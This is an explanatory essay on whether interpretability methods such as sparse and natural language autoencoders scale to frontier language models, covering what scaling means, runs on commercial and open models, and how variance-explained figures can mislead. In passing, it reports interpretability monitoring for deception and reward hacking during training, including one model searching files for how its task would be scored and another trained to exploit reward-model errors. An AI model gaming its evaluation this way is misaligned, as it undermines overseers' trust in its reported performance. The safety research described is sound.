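# What would count as interpretability reaching frontier scale

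## Three meanings of "scaling" in interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, rather than only recording their outputs. One approach, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal parts and steps that produce a given behaviour. Researchers need this work because engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that this gap could widen as models grow.

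When people ask whether interpretability "scales", they loosely mean whether its methods can keep pace with the models. They have argued over this for years, partly because the word covers three different claims and people often count evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Activations, the residual stream and features

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network produces at a given layer while processing a given piece of text. Activations change with every input, unlike the parameters, which stay fixed after training. In an informal 2022 note, Chris Olah compared the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to that program's memory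 while it runs.

Layers communicate by addition. Each layer reads the current list $x$, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Its attention heads $h$ go first, moving information from one position in the text to another, and its MLP block $m$ follows:

$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x')$$

This running sum is the residual stream. The MLP block consists of neurons, which each compute a single number. Each neuron then adds that number times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

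A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. The classic demonstration uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". When several features are active at once, the activation is their weighted sum, $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of a feature and $x_i$ its strength. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and uses the one it admits is slightly circular, that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The lack of a good definition is a problem because anyone who claims to have found most of a model's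 features needs some idea of how many there are.

A neuron doesn't always stand for one feature. Researchers have repeatedly found neurons that fire on several unrelated things, including a well-known one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but this interference stays low while most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network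 kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

How far this carries over to real language models is again in dispute. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its canonical examples. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), still expects something like superposition in the residual stream. The answer determines whether researchers can read the neurons directly or must first train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate overlapping concepts into features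 and study those instead.

### What researchers hope for, and the old worry

In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger sorts the possible gains into predicting, controlling and understanding models. For prediction, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to detect one property, such as whether the text is French or whether the model is about to misbehave. A crude way to control a model is to average its activations on angry texts, subtract the average on calm ones, and add the difference back in to make the model angrier. Understanding, in the strong sense, means recovering the algorithm the network carries out.

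Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had that strong sense in mind in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They hoped that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems, uncover new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. They began with the simplest cases available, models with one or two layers and no MLP blocks.

People have worried ever since that methods that work on such small models would fail on large ones. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes the current concerns about models above 70 billion parameters. There are too many possible combinations of components across layers to inspect by hand, superposition may get worse, and each output depends on so many attention heads that it is hard to tell which of them mattered. These are mostly expectations, and at least one set of measurements is evidence against them. *Architecture,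 Not Scale* (2026) found that the design of the attention heads predicted the shape of a circuit (a group of components that jointly perform a task) more reliably than model size did. Circuits occupied one or two heads in models whose heads shared some of their parameters, compared with tens to hundreds in models with the older design.

### Running, coverage and decision

On the running reading, a method scales if people can apply it to a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable in existence at a stated date, and get interpretable output. The standard example dates from May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. One of the resulting features fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and on pictures of it. When the researchers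 forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. So the method ran, and its output made sense. (Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model, so a strict judge could already quibble about "frontier".)

The coverage reading is much stricter, requiring the method to account for most of what a frontier model represents or computes. The 2024 result does not meet this standard. The autoencoders reconstructed at least 65% of the variation in the activations, but only at a single layer, and Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete. Percentages of this kind can also overstate how much an autoencoder captures. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at one layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even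 a hundredth, of the compute.

Cammarata's essay makes a claim about coverage. Based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood, and reports similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of top models' inner workings below 0.01%, according to Newsroom America's article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two figures almost certainly measure different quantities. Even if the 90% estimate holds for a frontier model, it is still an inventory of neurons, and the essay doesn't tie it to any safety decision.

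The decision reading requires that a method's findings change what a developer or regulator trains, releases, restricts or monitors. A very modest tool can meet this requirement. For example, a company might train a linear probe to detect requests for help with malware, and have its product refuse whenever the probe fires. The probe identifies one direction in the model's activations, which have several thousand dimensions, and doesn't explain how the model writes code or does anything else. The method has scaled on the decision reading but has hardly started to on the coverage reading. Less explanatory tools can also work better. Shone and Dunlap found that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than neurons chosen for their readable meaning.

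Conversely, interpretability could cover nearly all of a model without changing any decision. Suppose a laboratory receives an accurate description of every neuron in its new model the week before release. Staff search it and find neurons for lying. This tells them little because, as Templeton and colleagues caution about their own deception features, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The laboratory releases the model as planned.

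Among the three readings, the only one that implies another is coverage, since a method must run on a frontier model to cover it. Interpretability can change a decision about a model without running on it. Shone and Dunlap, who worked on models with public weights, also report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which developers use to remove hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. If a laboratory read their results and stopped using such a method on its flagship, interpretability would have changed a safety decision about a model on which no interpretability tool had been run.

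Two leading teams have shifted their goal from coverage towards decisions. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were turning from ambitious reverse engineering to solving safety problems directly. A summary of Nanda's 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, in which simple steering beat more complex methods. At Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift towards work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may catch less. People who agree on all the results could still disagree about whether these moves are a retreat from one kind of scaling or progress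 in another.

### How one reading turns into another

The slide is visible in the opening lines of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton and colleagues recall a major concern from eight months earlier, that their method would prove impractical on the best models of the day and would therefore "be unable to practically contribute to AI safety". This concern moves from the running reading to the decision reading and skips coverage. The paper then reports that the method does run. A reader who has accepted that a method must run on these models to help with safety can easily conclude that this one helps, but that doesn't follow, because running could be necessary without being sufficient. The premise was also doubtful, since findings from small models can inform decisions about large ones.

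Templeton and colleagues do not draw the bad inference. They warn against reading much into the mere existence of safety-relevant features, and they concede in their abstract that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features capture the model's computations. But the pattern persists in the closing paragraph of *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which presents whether current techniques can scale to frontier models as the field's central question and suggests that, if they can, the field may become a foundation for AI safety. The paragraph does not specify how much the techniques would have to explain or whose decisions they would have to change.

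### Model size, tool size and labour

People also use "scale" for three different quantities, and it is easy to read growth in one as growth in another.

The obvious meaning is the size of the model under study. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token, with all the others set to zero, to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Depending on which trend they quote, someone could argue that larger models are easier or harder to interpret.

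The size of an interpretability tool is separate from the size of the model it studies. The "34 million" in the abstract of *Scaling Monosemanticity* counts features in the largest autoencoder; Anthropic did not publish the size of Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, all on the same layer of the same model. Roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of their features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The largest autoencoder was thus 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many features that fired.

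Scaling can also mean reducing the human labour needed per finding. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "interpretability labor bottleneck" and ranks it as the field's most pressing challenge. Larger tools make it worse because people have more features to interpret, while automation reduces the work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but people no longer had to write each description by hand. A method can therefore come to need less labour per finding without being applied to a larger model.

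### The order of checks

Geiger wants researchers to fix their criteria for success in advance, and complains that some interpretability work embraces the "slipperiness" of not having any. An outside judge needs the same discipline, and can take the questions roughly in order of cost:

1. Write down the claim before looking at the results: which reading it uses, which model it concerns, and on what date that model was at the frontier. Record model size, tool size and labour separately.
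2. Check that the method ran on that model, and on how much of it. One layer is not the whole network.
3. If the claim is about coverage, find out what share of the model's activity the method describes, and then what share of its computation it explains.
4. Test whether the explanations are true of the model or merely sound right.
5. Compare the method with the simplest tool that could do the same job, which may be a probe, a bit of fine-tuning or just a better prompt.
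6. If the claim is about decisions, find the decision. Somebody must have trained, released, restricted or monitored something differently, and the judge should ask whether they would have done so anyway.

A coverage claim fails if it does not pass step 2, but a decision claim may still hold because it can rest on findings from a smaller model. In that case, the judge skips step 3 and has to ask instead whether those findings apply to the larger model.

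## Checking that a method runs on a frontier-size model

The claim that a method runs on a frontier-size model is harder to check than it looks, because "applied" usually means applied to a small part of the model, and people disagree about which models count as frontier. The resources needed to run these methods explain much of this.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, shallow network that researchers train on another model's activations. They feed a large amount of text through that model and record each token's activation at one chosen place. The autoencoder then learns to break each activation into a few features and reconstruct it from them.

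Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, the first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how far the activation points in a learned direction, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the result up or down, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A feature with strength zero is inactive. The second half, the decoder, adds up one direction per feature, weighted by strength:

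$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i\|$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which rises with the total strength of the active features. The researchers choose $\lambda$ to set how much error they will accept in exchange for fewer active features. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with millions of features could reconstruct an activation of a few thousand numbers by using so many features that nobody could interpret the result. The sum multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking all the strengths and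 lengthening the directions to compensate. On Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token, out of as many as 34 million.

After this procedure, a person or another model still has to work out what each feature means from the passages that activate it.

The penalty has a side effect, which is that it also pushes down the strengths of features that ought to be active. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped it. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the researchers fix the number of active features directly. At Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, gave each feature its own learned threshold and penalised the number of active features instead of their strength. (Both papers call the learned directions "latents".)

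### Scaling laws for the autoencoder

Before an expensive run, researchers have to decide how many features to include and how long to train. They make these choices using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs and used to predict the results of larger ones.

Training an autoencoder like those used on Sonnet takes compute roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations of the two using small amounts of compute. As compute increased, the lowest loss they reached fell approximately as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this trend to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run.

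Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. If cost is features times tokens, it grows as $n^{1.65}$, so doubling the dictionary (the full set of features) roughly triples the bill. They fitted the remaining error, on a scale where 1 means always guessing the average activation, as

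$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \log k \,-\, 0.017 \log n \,-\, 0.042 \log k \log n} + e^{\,-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \log k}$$

The second exponential doesn't contain $n$, so it sets a floor on the error that a bigger dictionary cannot lower. With 32 active features, that floor is 0.20, and increasing the dictionary from about 1 million features to about 16 million lowers the predicted error from 0.36 to 0.30.

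The result most relevant to frontier models comes from a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's architecture. With $k$ held constant, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and for these models the error also fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. An autoencoder that was large enough for last year's model is therefore probably too small for this year's.

All of these laws predict error, which is only a stand-in for what researchers want. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature could rebuild every activation perfectly and still be useless, because it would have an entry for each possible activation.

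### The runs of 2024

Sonnet came first, in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained their three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per token than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they chose the middle because they expected to find abstract features there. The team's largest earlier demonstration used a one-layer model, so the increase in scale was very large, although nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how large.

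OpenAI's run followed in June 2024. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken at one layer five-sixths of the way through the network. They split the text into pieces of only 64 tokens. Large autoencoders tend to have many dead features, which never fire, and in their tests without countermeasures as many as 90% of features died. They reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-feature run by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct the remaining error.

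The Gemma Scope project of August 2024 trained more than 2,000 autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of small models whose weights (parameters) Google lets anyone download. It covered every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, with separate autoencoders for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The two models have 26 and 42 layers, which makes 204 places, and two dictionary sizes at each place account for nearly all of the "more than 400" autoencoders in the main release. The larger total includes variants with different sparsity. Together, the autoencoders had over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. The project used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because regenerating them for every new autoencoder would have cost far more.

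In the same project, a team at Google chose to cover only the residual stream at 3 of the 46 layers in the largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters.

### Later autoencoder runs

DeepMind's successor project, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), trained autoencoders on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also trained transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the work took about 110 petabytes of storage, and the resulting tools have over a trillion parameters in total, dozens of times as many as the largest model they were trained on. Outside researchers have since used the tools, for instance in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

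A cross-layer transcoder follows features across all layers at once. A feature can read from one layer and write to every later one, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has worked with increasingly large models. It trained an autoencoder on layer 50 of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, according to its description of the tool. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two autoencoders trained on DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, as the first on any model of that scale. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers modified software for serving models to customers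 to also save activations, and collected 3 billion of them from a single layer.

The method has become routine at Anthropic. Its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through a late-training snapshot of the model. Staff picked out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, periodically sampled transcripts from training, and flagged those on which a feature's peak strength reached the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the worst ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature had fired while the model searched the file system for files on how its task would be scored. Anthropic had not done this on such a scale before. It was a harder test of whether the method runs than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration,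 because the autoencoder had to keep working on a model that was still changing.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder's output still needs interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method whose output is ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of active features with a written description, and uses copies of the studied model to write and read it:

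1. The original model, which stays unchanged, reads some text, and the researchers record an activation $h$ at one middle-to-late layer.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers put a scaled version of $h$ where that token's embedding would go. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of a few short passages.
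3. Another copy, the reconstructor, consists only of the layers up to the studied one. It receives $z$ but not $h$ or the original text. A learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its last activation into a guess at $h$.
4. Training changes both copies to reduce the average of $\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$, where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess.

The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it. But the formula doesn't require $z$ to be readable, so the two copies could learn a code that people can't read. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

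The researchers deal with this by starting from summaries. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the cut. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, both copies already produce sensible output. The summaries are guesses by a model that never saw the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces biases of unknown size.

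The researchers then train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. It samples its words at random, so they cannot pass the error back through the text as they would inside an ordinary network. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. A description gets a higher reward if its reconstruction error is smaller, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely. A further penalty helps keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict activations from descriptions by ordinary regression.

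Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the method on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had already used it to audit Opus 4.6 before release. The Mythos Preview card also reports results from it, under the name "activation verbalizer". The method's descriptions can include invented details, so showing that it runs on a model doesn't establish how far to trust them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) rules out NLAs, for now, for large-scale monitoring during training because they run too slowly. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and the researchers find it impractical to cover a whole transcript longer than roughly ten thousand tokens. When they measured how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, they applied the NLA to 50 tokens from each response, though some responses were thousands of tokens long. Ordinary autoencoders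 need little enough compute for large-scale monitoring during training, as the Mythos Preview work shows.

### Which models count as frontier, and on what date

There are at least four ways to decide whether a model is at the frontier, and they often disagree.

Parameter count is the easiest measure to use when a developer publishes it. Goodfire uses it to place today's frontier above a trillion parameters. The count matters for engineering because it determines how many machines a run needs. But it is a poor guide to ability because designs differ. A mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2, for example, uses only some of its parameters on any one token.

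Training compute tracks ability better but is harder to find out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published it for the models in these studies.

Ranking models by capability fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" best, and it doesn't require undisclosed figures. But the rankings depend on which tests are used, and outsiders can rank only the models they know about. For example, Anthropic has reported mathematical results from a research version of Claude that it had not released.

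Someone who cares about present harm might prefer the criterion of production use, meaning that people rely on the model now. Templeton and colleagues stress that they studied the exact version of Sonnet then in production. But companies also keep cheap and old models in production, so this criterion is the most lenient of the four.

Whether a model counts as frontier-size can depend as much on the date used for the comparison as on the criterion. That date could be the day of the model's release, the run, publication or the present. The day of the run is the fairest choice, because researchers can't study a model that doesn't exist yet. Publication is a reasonable substitute when they don't say when they did the work. The table uses publication dates and notes where the run was clearly earlier.

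| Model studied | Release | Publication of study | Gap in months | Frontier by size? | Frontier by capability rank? | In production use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | 2.5 | Unknown | No, Anthropic's own Claude 3 Opus ranked higher | Yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 | Size undisclosed, but the largest of its series | At release yes, by publication doubtful | Yes |
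| Gemma 2 (2B to 27B) | June 2024 | August 2024 | 1.5 | No | No | Open model, not Google's flagship |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | No | No | Open model, not Google's flagship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Undated post | – | Yes by parameters | Among the best open models | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3, but first used before release | Unknown | At the time of the audit yes, by publication no | Yes from release |
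| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | April 2026 | 0, with the run before release | Unknown | Yes | At least inside Anthropic |

(The gaps for the Gemma families count from the first models in each; the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 came out later.)

A model isn't at the frontier just because a method was run on it soon after its release. Gemma Scope followed its models within weeks, but those models were well below the best of the time. The 2024 runs on commercial models pass only by a generous standard. Sonnet passes because it was in production use, and GPT-4 passes either for the same reason or because of its rank more than a year earlier. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both in 2026, clearly pass when judged by capability on the day of the run. The claim in 2024 that autoencoders already ran on frontier models was therefore overstated, but it is wrong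 to say in December 2026 that interpretability methods have never run on one.

The Opus 4.6 row also shows how quickly a pass goes out of date. When the NLA paper came out in May 2026, Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview as its most advanced model. By late June, Anthropic (2026) had published a system card for another model, offered in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions similar documents for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in between. A team that needs even three months to adapt its tools will therefore tend to publish on a model that a better one has already replaced.

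### How a run can look bigger than it was

The most common mistake is to report results from one layer as if they covered the whole model. The Sonnet, GPT-4, R1, Llama, Kimi and Mythos Preview autoencoders each cover a single layer, as does an NLA. This is easy to miss if you read only the abstracts. OpenAI's abstract refers to training on "GPT-4 activations", and the layer appears only in the methods section.

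A single layer of the residual stream holds more than that layer's own output, because it contains the sum of everything earlier layers have written, though not what later layers will add. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much the choice of layer can matter. They studied a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. An NLA just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. An NLA two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned particular habits of the model but not the motive that connected them. If the team had tried only the later layer, they might have concluded that the method couldn't find the motive.

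Going from one layer to all of them is also a substantial step. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself, which they called untenable without more efficient methods. Published runs so far cover every layer of small models but only single layers of large ones. Gemma Scope 2 raised the size of the small models, but no published run covers every layer of a frontier model.

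A different error can arise when a model's size is undisclosed. The 2024 study of Sonnet supports the claim that autoencoders work on a mid-sized commercial model of early 2024. It cannot support any claim of the form "autoencoders work up to $N$ billion parameters", because Sonnet's parameter count is not public. A judge should mark such a claim as unknown, even if guesses about the size are plausible. Trends within a model family are still usable. OpenAI's finding that larger models need larger autoencoders compares models with the same design, so it holds whatever their exact sizes.

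Readers may also give results from a small model more weight when a paper's title names a large one. Gao and colleagues studied two model classes, GPT-4's and that of the far smaller GPT-2, and state in a footnote that they ran some experiments on only one. Their main results on whether simple explanations predict when a feature fires come from GPT-2 small. A similar problem can arise with variants of a method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls autoencoders a valuable tool for studying safety behaviour in the company's own models, and introduces a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. The researchers tested that version on the middle layer of an open model with 7 billion parameters. The original method works on a frontier Claude model, but whether this version does is an open question.

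Finally, the model studied may differ slightly from the one people use. Anthropic analysed various earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and warns that their behaviour may not fully represent that of the final version. NLAs seem to carry over between versions of the same model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they did not study this carefully. The difference hardly matters for a claim that a method runs on a frontier-size model, but it matters more if somebody wants to cite the result as evidence about the released product.

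### Who can run these methods

All of these methods need a model's activations, and the autoencoders need billions of them. Customers who use a model through a website or API see only text. So Anthropic's staff can run these methods on Claude and OpenAI's staff can run them on GPT-4, but outsiders need the developer's permission. Lieberum and colleagues said they built Gemma Scope partly because earlier large runs had used proprietary models, which made it hard for others to build on that work. OpenAI released code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing the GPT-4 features, but without GPT-4's weights, visitors cannot switch a feature on to see its effect.

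Outsiders can find it hard to check even how a model behaves. In one of the NLA experiments, Opus 4.6 tended to give an even number when asked for an odd one, because the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the effect appears not to replicate through the public interface, and they suspect the toy set-up doesn't produce robust behaviour.

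Open weights remove the legal obstacle, but researchers still have to pay for computing. Goodfire needed ten machines with eight GPUs each (the processors that run large models) for six hours to collect Kimi's activations, or roughly 480 GPU-hours. Each machine processed about 14,000 tokens a second, and the compressed data took up 33 terabytes. A simpler set-up on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. For an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a fraction of Kimi's size, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. A well-funded company or a large university group can afford either. When Goodfire released its R1 autoencoders, it acknowledged in *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* that most independent researchers would struggle to run the model at all, and it included databases of the passages on which each feature fired most strongly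 so that they could at least study those.

When a company says that a method it developed runs on its own closed frontier model, outsiders have to take its word for it. They can repeat the procedure on an open model, and Anthropic has released its NLA code along with trained NLAs for several open models. A successful repeat makes the company's claim more credible, but it is still a test on a different model.

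## Measuring how much of a model's activity is described

A method can run on a frontier model and still describe very little of it. Researchers need a fraction to say how much it describes, and the result depends heavily on the denominator they choose. OpenAI's autoencoder with 16 million features scores 98.2% on one measure of how well its reconstructions can stand in for GPT-4's activations, and 10% on another. Measures of this kind concern what the activations contain and don't test whether anyone can explain what the model does with that content.

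### Fraction of variance explained

This is the most common measure. Write $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the activation on token $t$ of some body of text, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ for its reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ for the average activation over the whole text:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. A method that does no better than that scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

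The score of at least 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for Sonnet means that, on an average token, fewer than 300 active features were enough to recover about two thirds of the variation at the middle layer. (With 65% of its features dead, the largest dictionary had only about 12 million live ones.)

Researchers can raise the share of variance explained by letting more features be active at once, without learning anything new about the model. For a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted predicts about 70% with 32 active features and about 79% with 256. Anyone interpreting the result then has eight times as many features to examine.

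The share of variance explained also depends on the text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models on a single domain, and they explained about 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope ones at every level of sparsity. Tokens near the start of a passage are also easier to reconstruct, so researchers who want a fair test sometimes discard the first 200 tokens of each passage. OpenAI used 64-token passages, which may have somewhat inflated its GPT-4 figures.

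The score also counts features that nobody can interpret. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's post about the work, says that many of the features fire with no clear pattern. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median autoencoder, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and in some autoencoders they supplied over 30%. So 65% of variance explained is an upper limit on the share that a person could understand from the features, and the true share is probably well below it.

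### When one direction carries most of the variance

Variance explained is an average over directions in activation space, weighted by how much activations vary along each direction. In many models, one direction has more weight than all the others combined because of a small number of "massive activations", enormous values that appear on a few tokens, often the first one in a text. These values depend little on the text's content, and they cause attention heads to attend to those tokens.

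Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in the middle layers of ten models and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Call its share $w$. An autoencoder reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies in the other directions, but the denominator still includes the dominant one. The unexplained share of everything else is therefore larger than the reported figure:

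$$\text{unexplained outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained overall}}{1 - w}$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The overall figure therefore understated the error by a factor of about 890.

The size of this problem varies widely across published dictionaries. The median understatement was about 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders. It was 98.8 times for Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for the Qwen models, but that figure is a bit unfair because Qwen Scope removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations from their test, the ratio fell to roughly 1.03. OpenAI avoids most of the problem by rescaling every activation to the same length.

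This could affect the Sonnet figure, because Anthropic multiplied all activations by one constant, which doesn't change each direction's share of the variance. If the autoencoder reconstructed a dominant direction almost perfectly, its overall score would be at least about that direction's share, so a score near 65% rules out a share like Qwen's 99.9%. But even if the dominant direction held only 30% of the variance, the autoencoder would have missed about half of the rest. Templeton and colleagues do not report the largest direction's share.

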